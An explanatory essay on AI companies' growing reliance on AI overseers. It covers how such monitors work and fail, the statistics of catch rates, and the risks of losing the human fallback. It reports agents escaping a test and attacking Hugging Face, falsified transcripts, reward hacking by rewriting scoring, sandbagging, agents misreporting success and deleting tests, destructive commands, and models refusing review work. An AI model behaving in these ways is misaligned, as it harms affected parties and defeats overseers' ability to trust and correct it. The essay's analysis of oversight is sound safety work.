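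OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with four automated layers that the company built for internal use. The first layer consists of probes, small programs that check the numbers a model computes as it works. Probes require little extra computation because the model has to compute those numbers anyway. In the second layer, another model acts as a reviewer. The third layer is an investigative agent, and the fourth is an automated investigation, after which people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it also audits current traffic. Because so much of the checking is automated, people can see only a small share of the sessions.

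AI systems are used to oversee other AI systems because of the speed of the work as well as its volume. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds would complete 180 steps in the 30 minutes that OpenAI's earlier monitor could take to alert a person. A person could approve each step beforehand, but that would slow the agent to human speed and remove much of the reason for using it.

Much of the work is also too specialised for most reviewers. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* tested whether AI auditors could tell original research code from versions altered to produce false results. One of the original studies had found that a model's preferences could pass to another model through training data. The altered version used different animals as the preferences and 1,000 training samples instead of 10,000, and the effect vanished. Neither change looks wrong in itself. A reviewer would have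 to know the subject well enough to suspect that 1,000 samples were too few, but the agents are supposed to save the time of researchers with that knowledge.

Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the companies that run them. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test specific claims about the companies' monitors. The evaluators would check, for example, whether the monitors cover all internal use, would detect agents running outside the company's control, and are trustworthy. A first pilot with OpenAI is planned.

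### An investigation too large to read

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped from a test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two employees of METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes a frank account of how the investigators worked.

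They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) compares the transcripts alone to 10,000 novels. If each novel took eight hours to read, three people reading eight hours a day would need about nine years.

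The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These AI analysts often managed large teams of other agents, which had more agents below them. The analysts looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to read. OpenAI raised the limit on how much text they could process from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, and the work used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. The analysts wrote well over 1,000 pages.

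The investigators checked some of this work by sampling. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the action that produced it, to estimate how much of the agents' communication the transcripts covered. They also compared their reconstructed times for the agents' actions with 20 exact times that OpenAI had recovered.

Sampling works well for questions with a definite answer but is much less useful for finding out why an agent acted as it did. Short passages were hard to interpret without a lot of context. The AI analysts' reports were often hard to understand and failed to highlight the most important findings. METR writes that the team had to defer substantially to the AI analysts.

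Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an analyst described a malicious and deceptive act without plainly calling it that. A second analyst, asked by the investigators to check the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the act. METR warns that its account may therefore be too charitable to the agents, or may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated they were.

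The team noticed no case of the analysts lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model as the analysts, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the analysts might have had the same faults as some of the agents they oversaw.

METR thinks better instructions could have reduced these problems, and that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But a human would have needed nine years, and METR says a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

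Albergotti concludes that using AI to counter AI "came up short". This fairly describes the analysts' judgement, but the investigators did get a detailed account within weeks, when the alternative was to leave most of the evidence unread. However, they lacked a good way to tell how wrong that account might be, because they knew only about the errors they had caught.

Monitoring the agents as they worked might have helped more. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. That system was not running at the time. OpenAI was judging its own product in hindsight, so the statement is weaker evidence than a live detection would be. If the statement is correct, an alert could have prevented the break-in that the three investigators later had to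 reconstruct.

### How much the auditors catch

A monitor can give each transcript a suspicion score, and its operator sets the threshold for flagging one. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more harmless transcripts. The share of harmless transcripts flagged is called the false-positive rate. A catch rate means little without it, because a monitor that flagged every transcript would catch all misconduct.

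Starting from METR's difficulties, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured this trade-off in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. They had several AI models search agent transcripts for reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability, for instance to hide a dangerous skill). METR's human reviewers had labelled the transcripts for misconduct in 2025. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best AI auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

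In one of the easy cases, an OpenAI model changed the scoring of a programming task so that every answer would pass, and described the effect in its written reasoning. Every AI auditor recognised this as cheating. The sandbagging cases were more artificial, because researchers had typically told the models to do badly and then removed those instructions from the recorded reasoning. A model that underperformed without such instructions might leave different traces, so the 80% may not hold in real use.

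Two newer models from Anthropic refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect different instructions would have solved the problem, but they kept the original wording so they could compare their results with METR's. A developer therefore can't assume that a newer model will take over its predecessor's checking without changes.

People can sometimes find what an AI auditor misses by reading the transcripts it scored as most suspicious. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models that would commit sabotage. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of them. A human auditor caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. Three models are too few to give a reliable catch rate, but the result is a good reason to keep a person in the process.

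An overseer's accuracy also depends on what it can read. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only its actions. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. The leading models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable, meaning that people could usually tell from the available evidence what the models were doing and whether they were working as intended. This may not last. Taylor and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

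A model's written reasoning is still its own account of its work, and METR found that agents in the July incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Probes avoid this problem by reading the model's internal numbers instead of its words. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and built probes that can detect it in real time at low cost. The company sells tools for studying models, so it has an interest in the result. Henry also wants investigators to look inside models, but quotes a Google DeepMind team that wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggled with large models doing long, complex tasks. Developers most need oversight for these tasks.

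### A million transcripts

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose that a developer has a million transcripts, of which 1,000 contain serious misconduct. A monitor that performs as well as the best auditors did on sandbagging catches 80% of the bad ones, or 800. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 49,950. The share of flags that are real is then

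800 ÷ (800 + 49,950) ≈ 1.6%

The monitor still saves reviewers time. If a person needs ten minutes for each transcript, checking all 50,750 flagged transcripts takes more than 1,000 eight-hour working days, while reading the full million would take nearly 21,000. But a reviewer who finds one real case in every 63 flags may stop looking carefully, and the monitor misses 200 bad transcripts.

The result depends heavily on how common the misconduct is. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests when it had deleted one of them. At a rate of 2%, a million sessions would include about 20,000 with such misrepresentations. The table shows how the same monitor would perform at four rates of misconduct.

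| Bad transcripts per million | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 400,000 | 25,000 | 94% |
| 20,000 | 16,000 | 49,000 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 8 | 50,000 | 0.02% |

The top row resembles many laboratory tests. In *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, for instance, each piece of code had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. One of the paper's measures is the chance that an auditor scores a sabotaged example higher than an honest one. This shows how well the auditor ranks examples, but a monitor that does well on it could still raise mostly false alarms in real use, where sabotage is presumably much rarer.

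Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible safeguard where people need to catch nearly every case. They think the same models are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, because a developer can correct for the known error rates:

share of bad transcripts = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-positive rate)

In the main example, the monitor flags 5.075% of transcripts, so the estimate is (5.075% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But this works only if the developer knows the error rates precisely. If the true false-positive rate were 5.1% and the developer assumed 5%, the estimate would be 0.23%, more than double the real figure. If misconduct were as common as in Zhang's study, the same mistake would only raise the estimate from 2% to about 2.1%. AI auditors are therefore much better at measuring common faults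 than rare and serious ones.

Another AI system can check the flags to reduce false alarms, as OpenAI's layers can do. If a second monitor with the same error rates reads the 50,750 transcripts that the first one flagged, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, it passes on 640 real cases and about 2,500 false alarms. One flag in five is then real, and a person could read all the remaining transcripts in about 65 working days. If the two monitors tend to make the same mistakes, the second removes fewer false alarms. Even if their mistakes are independent, the second monitor discards 160 of the real cases that the first caught, so 360 of the 1,000 bad transcripts never reach a person.

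## How reliance on AI overseers becomes hard to undo

An AI company could switch off its AI overseers within a day. Unlike ending solar geoengineering, this would not involve grounding aircraft or removing carbon first. But the company can safely give up an AI overseer only if something else can do its work. The human fallback is the people, skills, tools and procedures that could take over. It can shrink even while the off switch still works.

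### Being allowed to stop, and being able to

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading firm, installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, cite the case as evidence that one bad change can do severe harm when ordinary controls fail.

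The Knight Capital case also shows the difference between a nominal and a practical power to stop. The company had the nominal power, since it was entitled to turn off its own computers, but its practical power depended on somebody noticing the fault, understanding it and acting in time to limit the losses. At the rate Knight Capital was losing money, an alert that took 30 minutes to reach a person, as alerts from OpenAI's earlier monitor could, would have arrived after about $300 million of losses.

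Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for similar gaps in AI companies, using methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They count control as lost when people can no longer reliably check, reverse or halt AI agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. By that definition, a company can lose control of an agent it still has full authority to shut down.

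Carlucci and colleagues based their model of a typical developer on public documents, which name nobody with the power to pause or restrict an AI model. The documents name a role that can temporarily extend a model's use before an audit, but none that can cut it back. A stop order might also come too late because the company's procedures delayed it or the warning was still in a queue. Companies may have filled these gaps internally, and Carlucci and colleagues did not observe any company at work.

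Some organisations can stop their AI agents when something goes wrong. UK AISI paused its riskiest tests after its agents acted against real people, and by 1 October 2026 it was able to resume most of its testing. But those tests could wait, and pausing them stopped the agents themselves. If a company switched off only its AI overseers, its agents would keep working without that oversight.

### More work than reviewers can read

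Human review can become a smaller part of oversight without anyone deciding to reduce it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that people at Anthropic read roughly 30 summaries a week from the company's layered monitoring system. Suppose a company's agents complete 3,000 sessions a week and people review 30 of them, or 1%. If the number of sessions doubles every six months, it reaches 192,000 a week after three years, and 30 reviews then cover less than 0.02% of them.

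The staff needed to return to full human review grows as fast as the number of sessions. At ten minutes a session, reading every session would take about 13 full-time reviewers at the start and 800 after three years. A company that gave up full human review when it needed 13 people could not restore it three years later by rehiring them.

Carlucci and colleagues describe how other controls might weaken along with review. Staff grant exceptions to an agent's permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each decision may be sensible, but they all result from the same pressures: wanting to work faster, being tired of false alarms and trusting the agent more over time. As a result, controls that should back each other up weaken at the same time.

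People can still stay informed by reading a random sample of sessions. The precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size, so reading 30 sessions a week is about as informative when there are 192,000 as when there are 3,000. If 2% of sessions contain misconduct, reviewers should see about 31 cases in a year's sample of 1,560, enough to notice a large change. If only 0.1% do, reviewers should see one or two, and there is a 21% chance that they see none. Sampling lets people track common faults at any volume, but it can't replace an overseer whose job is to catch rare ones.

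### What happens to unused skills

The classic account of skill loss is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply it to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). The more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. People who start work after the automation arrives may never learn the skill.

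Some of the most direct measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced such software with the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). According to The Hospitalist, the researchers said each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

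The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so the season or the mix of patients may have changed, for instance if doctors kept the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

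A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted procedures that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which is related to the Polish study's measure but not the same. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

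| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' results did not change significantly once the AI was removed. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in that last phase, so their results are uncertain. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. A loss of two to five percentage points would therefore fit both studies. The Polish centres were also still using AI in other procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and may have recovered any lost habits.

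The evidence on programmers is less exact. It gives reasons to expect poor oversight but doesn't measure how much skill a developer loses over a year. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers also became distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple faults hard to find and fix. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention.

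In both colonoscopy studies, the doctors still held the instrument and searched the bowel themselves. When an AI overseer reads a million transcripts, people take almost no part in reviewing most of them, so the loss of practice could be greater. But few people were ever skilled at reading agents' transcripts. The older skill at risk is knowing a company's code well enough to see that something is wrong with it.

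### AI-written tests for AI

Dependence becomes circular when AI systems write the monitors, tests and logs that people later use to check AI systems. Suppose an agent overlooks leap years when it writes a calendar program and again when it writes the tests, so no test includes 29 February. The program passes every test, and a reviewer who trusts the tests sees nothing wrong. The next agent then treats both the program and the tests as examples of how the company does things.

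Over months, an agent's tests and explanations become part of the standard by which people judge its later work, a process Carlucci and colleagues call codebase saturation. Reviewers also tend to read an agent's explanation before or alongside its code, so even a careful reviewer may check whether the code fits the explanation instead of independently checking whether the code is correct.

Barrett and colleagues found a more serious version of this problem when they reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The six reviewers spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in that argument. One concern was that the company uses AI to build and evaluate the safety systems meant to constrain AI. If one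 model weakened those systems, a more capable successor could get past them more easily.

The reviewers thought deliberate weakening by a misaligned model had low to moderate plausibility, but that this was rising. They thought over-reliance was highly plausible unless the company had robust oversight, and it could happen even with a fully aligned model. Teams first delegate small tasks, such as writing documentation. When the results are good, they give the model more freedom and check its work less, until the staff no longer understand the system well enough to recognise a fault. Barrett and colleagues call this "functional loss of control", meaning that the organisation still has its authority but lacks the knowledge to use it.

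Both papers describe what could happen, and neither documents a case in which an AI-written test hid a dangerous fault. Sean Fillingham and James Walpole worked on both, so the papers don't independently confirm each other. A company can break the circular dependence by having people write some of the tests and preventing AI systems from changing them. It can restore an old version of a test in minutes, but someone still has to understand the test well enough to vouch for it, and old tests may not cover what new agents can do.

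### Overseers that miss the same things

A second AI overseer helps only insofar as it catches what the first one misses. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI systems are more prone than human employees to fail in the same way at the same time. Copies of a model share the same training, whereas human reviewers have had different educations. METR's AI analysts, for instance, ran on the same model as some of the agents they investigated.

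Let each of two overseers miss a share *m* of bad transcripts, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If each overseer misses 20% and either can raise an alarm, 1,000 bad transcripts give these results:

| Correlation *r* | Missed by both | Flagged by only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 320 |
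| 0.5 | 120 | 160 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 |

If two AI overseers make identical errors, the second adds nothing. They never disagree about a bad transcript, so a developer who treated agreement as a sign of accuracy would be most confident in the worst pair. That confidence could then lead the developer to employ fewer human reviewers.

The correlations in the table are invented, and the real ones still need to be researched. Which monitoring methods share failures is among the questions that Taylor, the lead author of *Loss of Oversight*, would most like to see studied. People share errors too, especially if they all trust the same software. A developer can lower the correlation by using another company's model, a probe or a person with a different background. The developer can therefore undo this kind of dependence fairly easily if it measures the problem before letting the reviewers go.

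### Rules that take monitoring for granted

Companies and governments are starting to make decisions that assume monitoring is in place. UK AISI made real-time monitoring one of three conditions for resuming its riskiest tests. METR suggests that measuring a monitor's performance could help determine how much monitoring a powerful agent needs for safe use. This is sensible, but it makes permission to use the agent depend on the monitor. Where agents work faster than people can read, only software can do this monitoring.

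The law can add to this reliance indirectly. According to Carlucci and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires the leading developers to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's code of practice requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. Public accounts of how developers meet duties like these describe automated monitoring in some detail. A company that stopped using its AI monitors would therefore have to change both its software and its explanation of why its agents were safe.

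Some rules work against this lock-in. As Mitchell and colleagues note, the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to intervene and to override or reverse what a system does. A company that took this requirement seriously would have to keep staff capable of such oversight. But such rules do little to address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision, so people may have only nominal power to stop the system. Institutional reliance is also the least certain of these routes to lock-in, since companies write their own safety frameworks and can revise them.

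### A safeguard that may weaken with time

All this would matter less if AI oversight stayed as good as it is now. In *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor and colleagues concluded that it probably won't unless developers act. Current methods depend on properties of today's models. Most importantly, many models reason in text that people can read. They also store memories and exchange messages as text, and have only a limited ability to recognise and outwit tests. Future models might do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read directly. Monitors would then have to judge agents mainly by their actions, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that this works far less well.

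The report identifies more than 20 ways oversight could degrade. UK AISI's summary of the findings, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says existing techniques largely work well on today's models, but newer ones are not ready to replace them. Taylor's personal verdict was "Not great, not terrible." Much of the forecast rests on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning would become dominant and whether monitoring models' actions could prevent enough harm.

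By December the institute also had measurements from testing new models before their release. These showed some of these properties weakening faster than expected, as Taylor and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Because the same institute had made the forecast, outside evidence is useful. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have found similar declines in their own recent models. It adds that UK AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

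The safeguard could therefore get worse while companies rely on it more. Suppose agents produce 1,000 bad transcripts a year and the overseer catches 80% of them, missing 200. If the agents' work then quadruples and the catch rate falls to 60%, the overseer misses 1,600 of 4,000 bad transcripts, eight times as many as before. But its catches also triple, from 800 to 2,400, and a manager who saw only that number would think the overseer had improved. UK AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because many of the relevant properties are not routinely tracked.

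Solar geoengineering has no close parallel to this, because sunlight doesn't change in ways that get it past the particles. But unlike climate engineers, AI developers can choose to preserve readable reasoning, because it depends on how they build their models. Taylor and colleagues also advise them to keep the most informative signals out of training, so that models don't learn to produce whatever the monitor rewards.

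### The case that people can still get out

AI tools can also improve people's understanding, as they did in METR's investigation. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while using AI and showed no clear sign of getting worse without it. Whether people learn from a tool or come to rely on it probably depends on how they use it. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses that make users think, and employers to rotate reviewers and protect their skills.

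Software is also easier to replace than a railway or a fleet of aircraft. A company can run a new monitor alongside the old one, compare the results and switch back if the new one is worse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating work to AI does not by itself take power away from people, who may still have effective decision rights, ways of replacing the system and institutions that can change the arrangement.

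Carlucci and colleagues warn that when a company upgrades an agent, the agent's behaviour changes overnight while the monitors are still set up for the previous version. Replacing one AI overseer with another ends a company's dependence on a particular product but does not reduce its dependence on AI oversight. To bring people back into oversight, the company would have to hire them, teach them a codebase written largely by agents, and give them time to learn what its faults look like.

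## What would happen if AI oversight were withdrawn

Until people were ready to take over the oversight, a company that had lost its AI overseers could either let its agents run unchecked or stop them too. A government that lost solar geoengineering could not similarly stop the warming caused by carbon dioxide already in the air. AI oversight therefore has only a partial counterpart to termination shock. In most cases, the company could avoid a surge of harm by stopping its agents, though it would lose a great deal of work. The exceptions are cases in which people could not stop the agents, or in which stopping them would do too much damage.

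### Five conditions for a shock

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between termination shock and the withdrawal of AI oversight, so the test used here is an original one. Withdrawing a safeguard causes a lasting shock if:

1. the hazard persists without the safeguard;
2. the hazard grew while the safeguard was in place;
3. protection ends faster than the hazard does;
4. replacing the protection is slow;
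5. nobody can switch off the hazard itself.

If emissions continued, large-scale solar geoengineering would clearly meet four of these conditions. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and masked warming grows for as long as emissions exceed removal. The particles are almost gone after three years, while removing the carbon dioxide takes decades. Only the speed of replacement is in doubt, because it depends on whether any country keeps spare aircraft.

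### What the overseers hold back

An overseer that blocks a command leaves the agent unchanged, so the danger returns when the overseer stops. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second AI model reviews actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which the agent tried to end processes across some 2,000 units of the company's computing system and queued deletions that would have wiped out training work on hundreds of chips. The overseer flagged the commands in time.

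This condition does not apply to every kind of AI oversight. A model that learned good behaviour from an AI grader keeps what it learned after the developer switches the grader off, so losing the grader would affect only later training.

Overseers also let companies give agents more work, so the hazard they hold back tends to grow. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets agents run for hours without interruption. Among its business customers, people who use the mode complete about 25% more code changes, though they may have been more productive to begin with.

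Suppose that a firm's agents complete 50,000 sessions a day, that 0.1% of these are harmful, and that the overseer catches 80% of the harmful ones. It then catches 40 harmful sessions a day and misses 10. The 40 correspond to masked warming, because their harm would appear if oversight stopped. If the number of sessions doubles, this hidden harm rises to 80 sessions a day, while the harm that managers experience rises only from 10 to 20. If better alignment halved the harmful share over the same period, the hidden harm would stay at 40. Solar geoengineering differs here, because nobody can reduce the amount of heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps.

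The closest published argument is in *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024), which contends that protection that only delays a serious accident can do net harm, because a stronger system will by then be able to do more damage. This follows only if an accident is inevitable and protection cannot improve quickly enough to prevent it. The paper defends both assumptions, partly by arguing that preventing damage takes more precision than causing it. Its argument concerns when an accident happens, and counts against adopting some safeguards at all. The comparison with termination shock supports the weaker conclusion that a company should know what harm its AI overseers are preventing before it relies on being able to stop using them.

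### Protection that ends in seconds

If injections stopped, the particles already in the stratosphere would leave operators several months to restart them. An AI overseer's protection ends as soon as the software stops responding, so operators have no similar period in which to restore it.

Short interruptions happen regularly. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?*, an independent tracker, counted 17 incidents affecting Anthropic's Claude models in the 12 months to August 2026, averaging 49 minutes each. The firm in the example would start about 1,700 sessions in that time. Anthropic's incident log for 29 September, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), records errors from 14:00 UTC and the recovery of most services by 14:59.

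That outage also prevented many people from starting coding agents. When an overseer and the agents it checks depend on the same supplier, they tend to fail together, and agents that are down can't do harm. An overseer from a different company is more likely to catch mistakes that the agents' own model would miss, but it can also fail while the agents keep working. A firm that uses one needs a rule for what the agents should do when the overseer stops responding.

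Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes two such rules in Claude Code. If the company's server returns no verdict on an action, the software blocks the action, which stops the agent. If auto mode is unavailable when a session begins, for example because Anthropic has temporarily turned it off, the session starts in a manual mode that passes the overseer's job to the user by asking for approval before most commands.

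Anthropic's evidence suggests that people are bad at reviewing an agent's permission requests. The company paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks with an agent. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

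Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than with their own code. Even so, the gap is too wide for a company to assume that manual approval is an adequate replacement. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can safely take over from a failing AI system only if they know enough about the current situation. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

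### How long a replacement takes

A firm could replace a lost overseer with another company's model, possibly within minutes if it had already connected and tested one. But the replacement may also be unavailable. Lyon (2026), in *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*, reported that users had trouble with Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini on the same day in September 2026. If the outage is short, the firm can wait for it to end.

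Replacing a model permanently can take much longer, as the US Department of Defense found in 2026. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on limits on its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the department designated the company a supply chain risk. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model by June. By 10 September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, an official told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A Korean news report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), cites the BBC in placing the end of the process in early October. The department had planned to finish by the end of August,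 but too many of its systems contained Claude.

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of one's view of the dispute. The department was replacing tools for research and intelligence analysis, not AI overseers, and it could keep using many of those tools until their replacements were ready. If an overseer became unavailable immediately and took eight months to replace, its owner would have to decide what the agents should do in the meantime.

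### Two hundred reviewers

The firm in the example has 200 people who could review agents' work, and each can read 40 sessions a day, or one every 12 minutes. Together they can read

200 × 40 = 8,000 sessions a day

This is 16% of the 50,000 sessions. If the AI overseer disappeared, the firm would have to cut its agents' work by 84% or leave 42,000 sessions a day unchecked. If it kept the same staff while the work grew, its position would get steadily worse:

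| Sessions a day | Share that 200 people can review | Cut needed to review everything | Reviewers needed without a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 16% | 84% | 1,250 |
| 100,000 | 8% | 92% | 2,500 |
| 200,000 | 4% | 96% | 5,000 |

The firm and its staff are invented, but the volume is realistic. OpenAI's monitor handled at least 130,000 sessions a day, and 200 such reviewers could read about 6% of them. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months only about 1,000 conversations, or about seven a day, triggered moderate-severity alerts for people to review, and none triggered the highest level. A team that needs to handle seven alerts a day has no reason to keep enough staff to read 130,000 sessions.

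Reviewers could still miss harm in the sessions they read. If they were no better than Anthropic's testers, they would catch 13.6% of the harmful sessions among the 16% they read, or about 2% of all harmful sessions. They would probably do better, because reading a session for 12 minutes is a different task from approving a command in the middle of other work. But if they chose sessions at random, they could catch at most 16% of the harmful ones.

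The firm could also have people read only the sessions that involved customer data, money or its live systems. If these were only one session in ten, there would be 5,000 a day, and 200 people could read them all. The firm could remove dangerous permissions from the other agents and let them continue. It would then lose much less than 84% of its work, as long as its records showed which agents had access to what.

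### Stopping the agents as well

Cutting the agents' work means losing some of its benefits, but it removes the hazard along with the safeguard. UK AISI did this when it paused its riskiest tests. The most important difference between the two cases is that solar geoengineering offers no such option, because the carbon dioxide already emitted stays in the atmosphere. If the danger from UK AISI's tests had persisted in the same way, the institute could only have strengthened its controls.

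The exit cost of AI oversight is therefore mainly the value of the work that stops, multiplied by the time it takes to restore oversight. Suppose that each of the 42,000 sessions saves an hour of human work. If they stopped, the firm would lose as much work each day as if it had lost 5,250 full-time staff. Most firms could bear that for an hour. But if replacing the oversight took several months, managers would be under great pressure to restart the agents without proper checks, which could be dangerous even if the pause itself was safe.

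A pause also cannot undo what the agents have already done. If an agent stops halfway through moving customer records, some will be in the new system and others in the old one, and someone will have to sort them out. Sienicki and Sienicki note that shutdown works only if people can recognise the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and stop it without creating a greater hazard. They also distinguish stopping one component from stopping the process it belongs to. For example, several copies of an agent may be running, or other programs may already have acted on its output.

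### When a pause would fail

The first difficulty arises when people depend on what the agents do. A firm can delay a software update, but a hospital that relied on agents to allocate beds and order blood might harm patients by shutting the agents down. As Sienicki and Sienicki describe, it would have the authority to do so but no workable alternative. If stopping the agents would do more harm than leaving them unchecked for a while, all five conditions hold in practice, and withdrawing oversight could cause a real shock.

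An organisation can keep using an AI system that it officially considers a risk. The Department of Defense designated Claude a risk in February but kept using it, and took about eight months to replace it. This is imperfect evidence, because the dispute was about the terms of use, not dangerous behaviour by the model. The department might have acted much faster if Claude had been sabotaging its work.

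Competition is another obstacle. If researchers discovered a fault in an oversight method that every major developer used, the developers would all be safer if they all paused, but one that paused alone would lose customers to those that carried on. Pausing alone would still prevent harm by that developer's own agents, so it would be more useful than one country ending its emissions, which does little to lower the world's temperature. But it would not protect anyone from the other developers' agents.

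A government could order all of them to pause if it knew what was happening and had the power to act. Writing about the EU AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that occasional checks do not give regulators suitable tools for overseeing agents or intervening in what they do. The EU has also postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

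Some developers publish their models' weights, the internal numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable computers can then run copies, and the developer cannot recall them. In this respect, published weights are like carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere. But the developer's overseers usually do not check those copies, so withdrawing the overseers would not make the copies more dangerous.

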